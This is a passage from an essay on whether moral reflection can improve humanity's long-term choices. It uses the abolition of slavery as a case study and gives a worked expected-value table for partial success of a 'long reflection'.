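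Even if there are no moral facts, careful thought can improve people's choices. Much moral disagreement is about what will happen. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects, and better evidence could bring them together. People can also discover through thought that their aims are inconsistent. MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that John Rawls revived moral philosophy in the 1970s by treating it rather like linguistics. Linguists look for rules that explain speakers' sense of which sentences sound right, and they can get surprising results without assuming that a grammar exists apart from speakers. Rawls proposed that we go back and forth between judgements about cases and general principles, revising each in the light of the other. A person or a society could learn in this way what it is committed to, though two societies might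 find that they were committed to different things.

### What ended slavery

The abolition of slavery seems to be the best evidence that moral reflection works. MacAskill told the Future of Life Institute that ethical reflection was at least part of what broke down prejudices like those behind slavery. In Britain and its colonies, argument, self-interest and revolt all contributed to abolition.

Arguments against slavery existed long before they achieved much. Gregory of Nyssa, a Christian bishop, condemned slave ownership in the fourth century, yet Christians went on owning slaves for another fifteen hundred years. The arguments gained influence when people organised around them. British campaigners founded a society against the slave trade in 1787, and within five years hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom had nothing to gain, had signed petitions to Parliament. Parliament ended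 the British slave trade in 1807, and in 1833 it voted to free most of the enslaved people in the empire.

Historians disagree about how much self-interest contributed to British abolition. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean sugar colonies lost their economic importance. Seymour Drescher later replied that the slave trade was still thriving when Parliament ended it. Self-interest did influence the terms of emancipation. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved.

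Enslaved people also fought for their freedom. Those in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose up in 1791, and France abolished slavery three years later. When Napoleon tried to restore it, they defeated his army and founded Haiti. Tens of thousands rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831, less than two years before Parliament voted for emancipation. In the United States, slavery ended only after a civil war.

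We can't rerun history without one of these causes, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Argument alone had failed for centuries. Revolts had usually failed too, and the one in Jamaica might have led only to harsher repression if much of the British public had not already believed that the rebels had a just cause. According to Forethought's essay, many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain, so today's worldwide agreement reflects British power as well as many separate judgements.

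The essay also warns that we naturally see history as progress, because history produced the values we judge it by. This objection is weaker for slavery than for most cases, since enslaved people were resisting slavery long before the societies around them condemned it.

MacAskill's comparison of moral theories is more vulnerable to this objection. He argues that we can judge a theory partly by how well its followers' boldest claims have held up. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, defended homosexuality when hardly anyone else did, and his fellow utilitarian Mill campaigned for women's right to vote. Immanuel Kant, the most famous opponent of judging acts by their consequences, ranked the races and thought women had no place in civil society. This suggests that argument can lead people to views well ahead of their time. But the sample is tiny, the comparison judges past claims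 by today's values, and Mill, who worked in the administration of British India, had what MacAskill calls regressive views about colonialism.

Enslaved people helped to end slavery by testifying, escaping and rebelling. Many of the questions left for a long reflection lack this kind of pressure from those affected. Farms kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot organise. The makers of digital minds may train them never to complain, and people who are never born cannot speak for themselves. Progress in such cases would have to depend much more on argument. MacAskill estimates that Peter Singer's arguments about animals and distant strangers have changed the beliefs and actions of tens of thousands of people, which is impressive for one philosopher. But factory farming has grown enormously since Singer began to write against it.

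### What partial success would be worth

Quakers, radicals and conservative evangelicals worked together to end slavery because they could all see that it was intolerable, even though they did not agree on an ideal society. A long reflection might succeed in the same way. People who reflect in different ways may rule out the same futures even if they never choose the same one. Clara and her copy, for example, disagree about how many people there should be, but both would reject a universe full of misery.

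The value of partial success depends on how bad the worst futures are. Suppose that extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. Without reflection, there is a 10% chance of the best future, a 70% chance of a pleasant one worth 0.1, and a 20% chance of a terrible one. Partial success removes the terrible future and keeps the relative probabilities of the other two the same.

| Value of the terrible future | Expected value without reflection | Expected value with the worst ruled out | Share of the possible gain |
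|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 5% |
| −1 | −0.03 | 0.21 | 24% |
| −5 | −0.83 | 0.21 | 57% |

If the terrible future is no worse than extinction, ruling it out achieves very little of what complete success would, because people still would not have found the best future. If the terrible future contains enormous suffering, ruling it out could be worth more than everything reflection might achieve afterwards. So people who worry most about suffering have good reason to value a reflection that never reaches a final answer, while those who care most about reaching the best future have much less reason to.

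Partial success could also include a fair settlement. Some moral views require very little by cosmic standards, such as a protected Earth or a single galaxy of people living as they do now. Setting aside a small fraction of all resources would almost completely satisfy anyone with such a view. People could agree to this early and keep arguing about the rest.

People would still have to enforce what they agreed. If 99% of them ruled out a future full of suffering and the other 1% controlled a proportional share of the galaxies, people who had not ruled it out would control 200 million galaxies.
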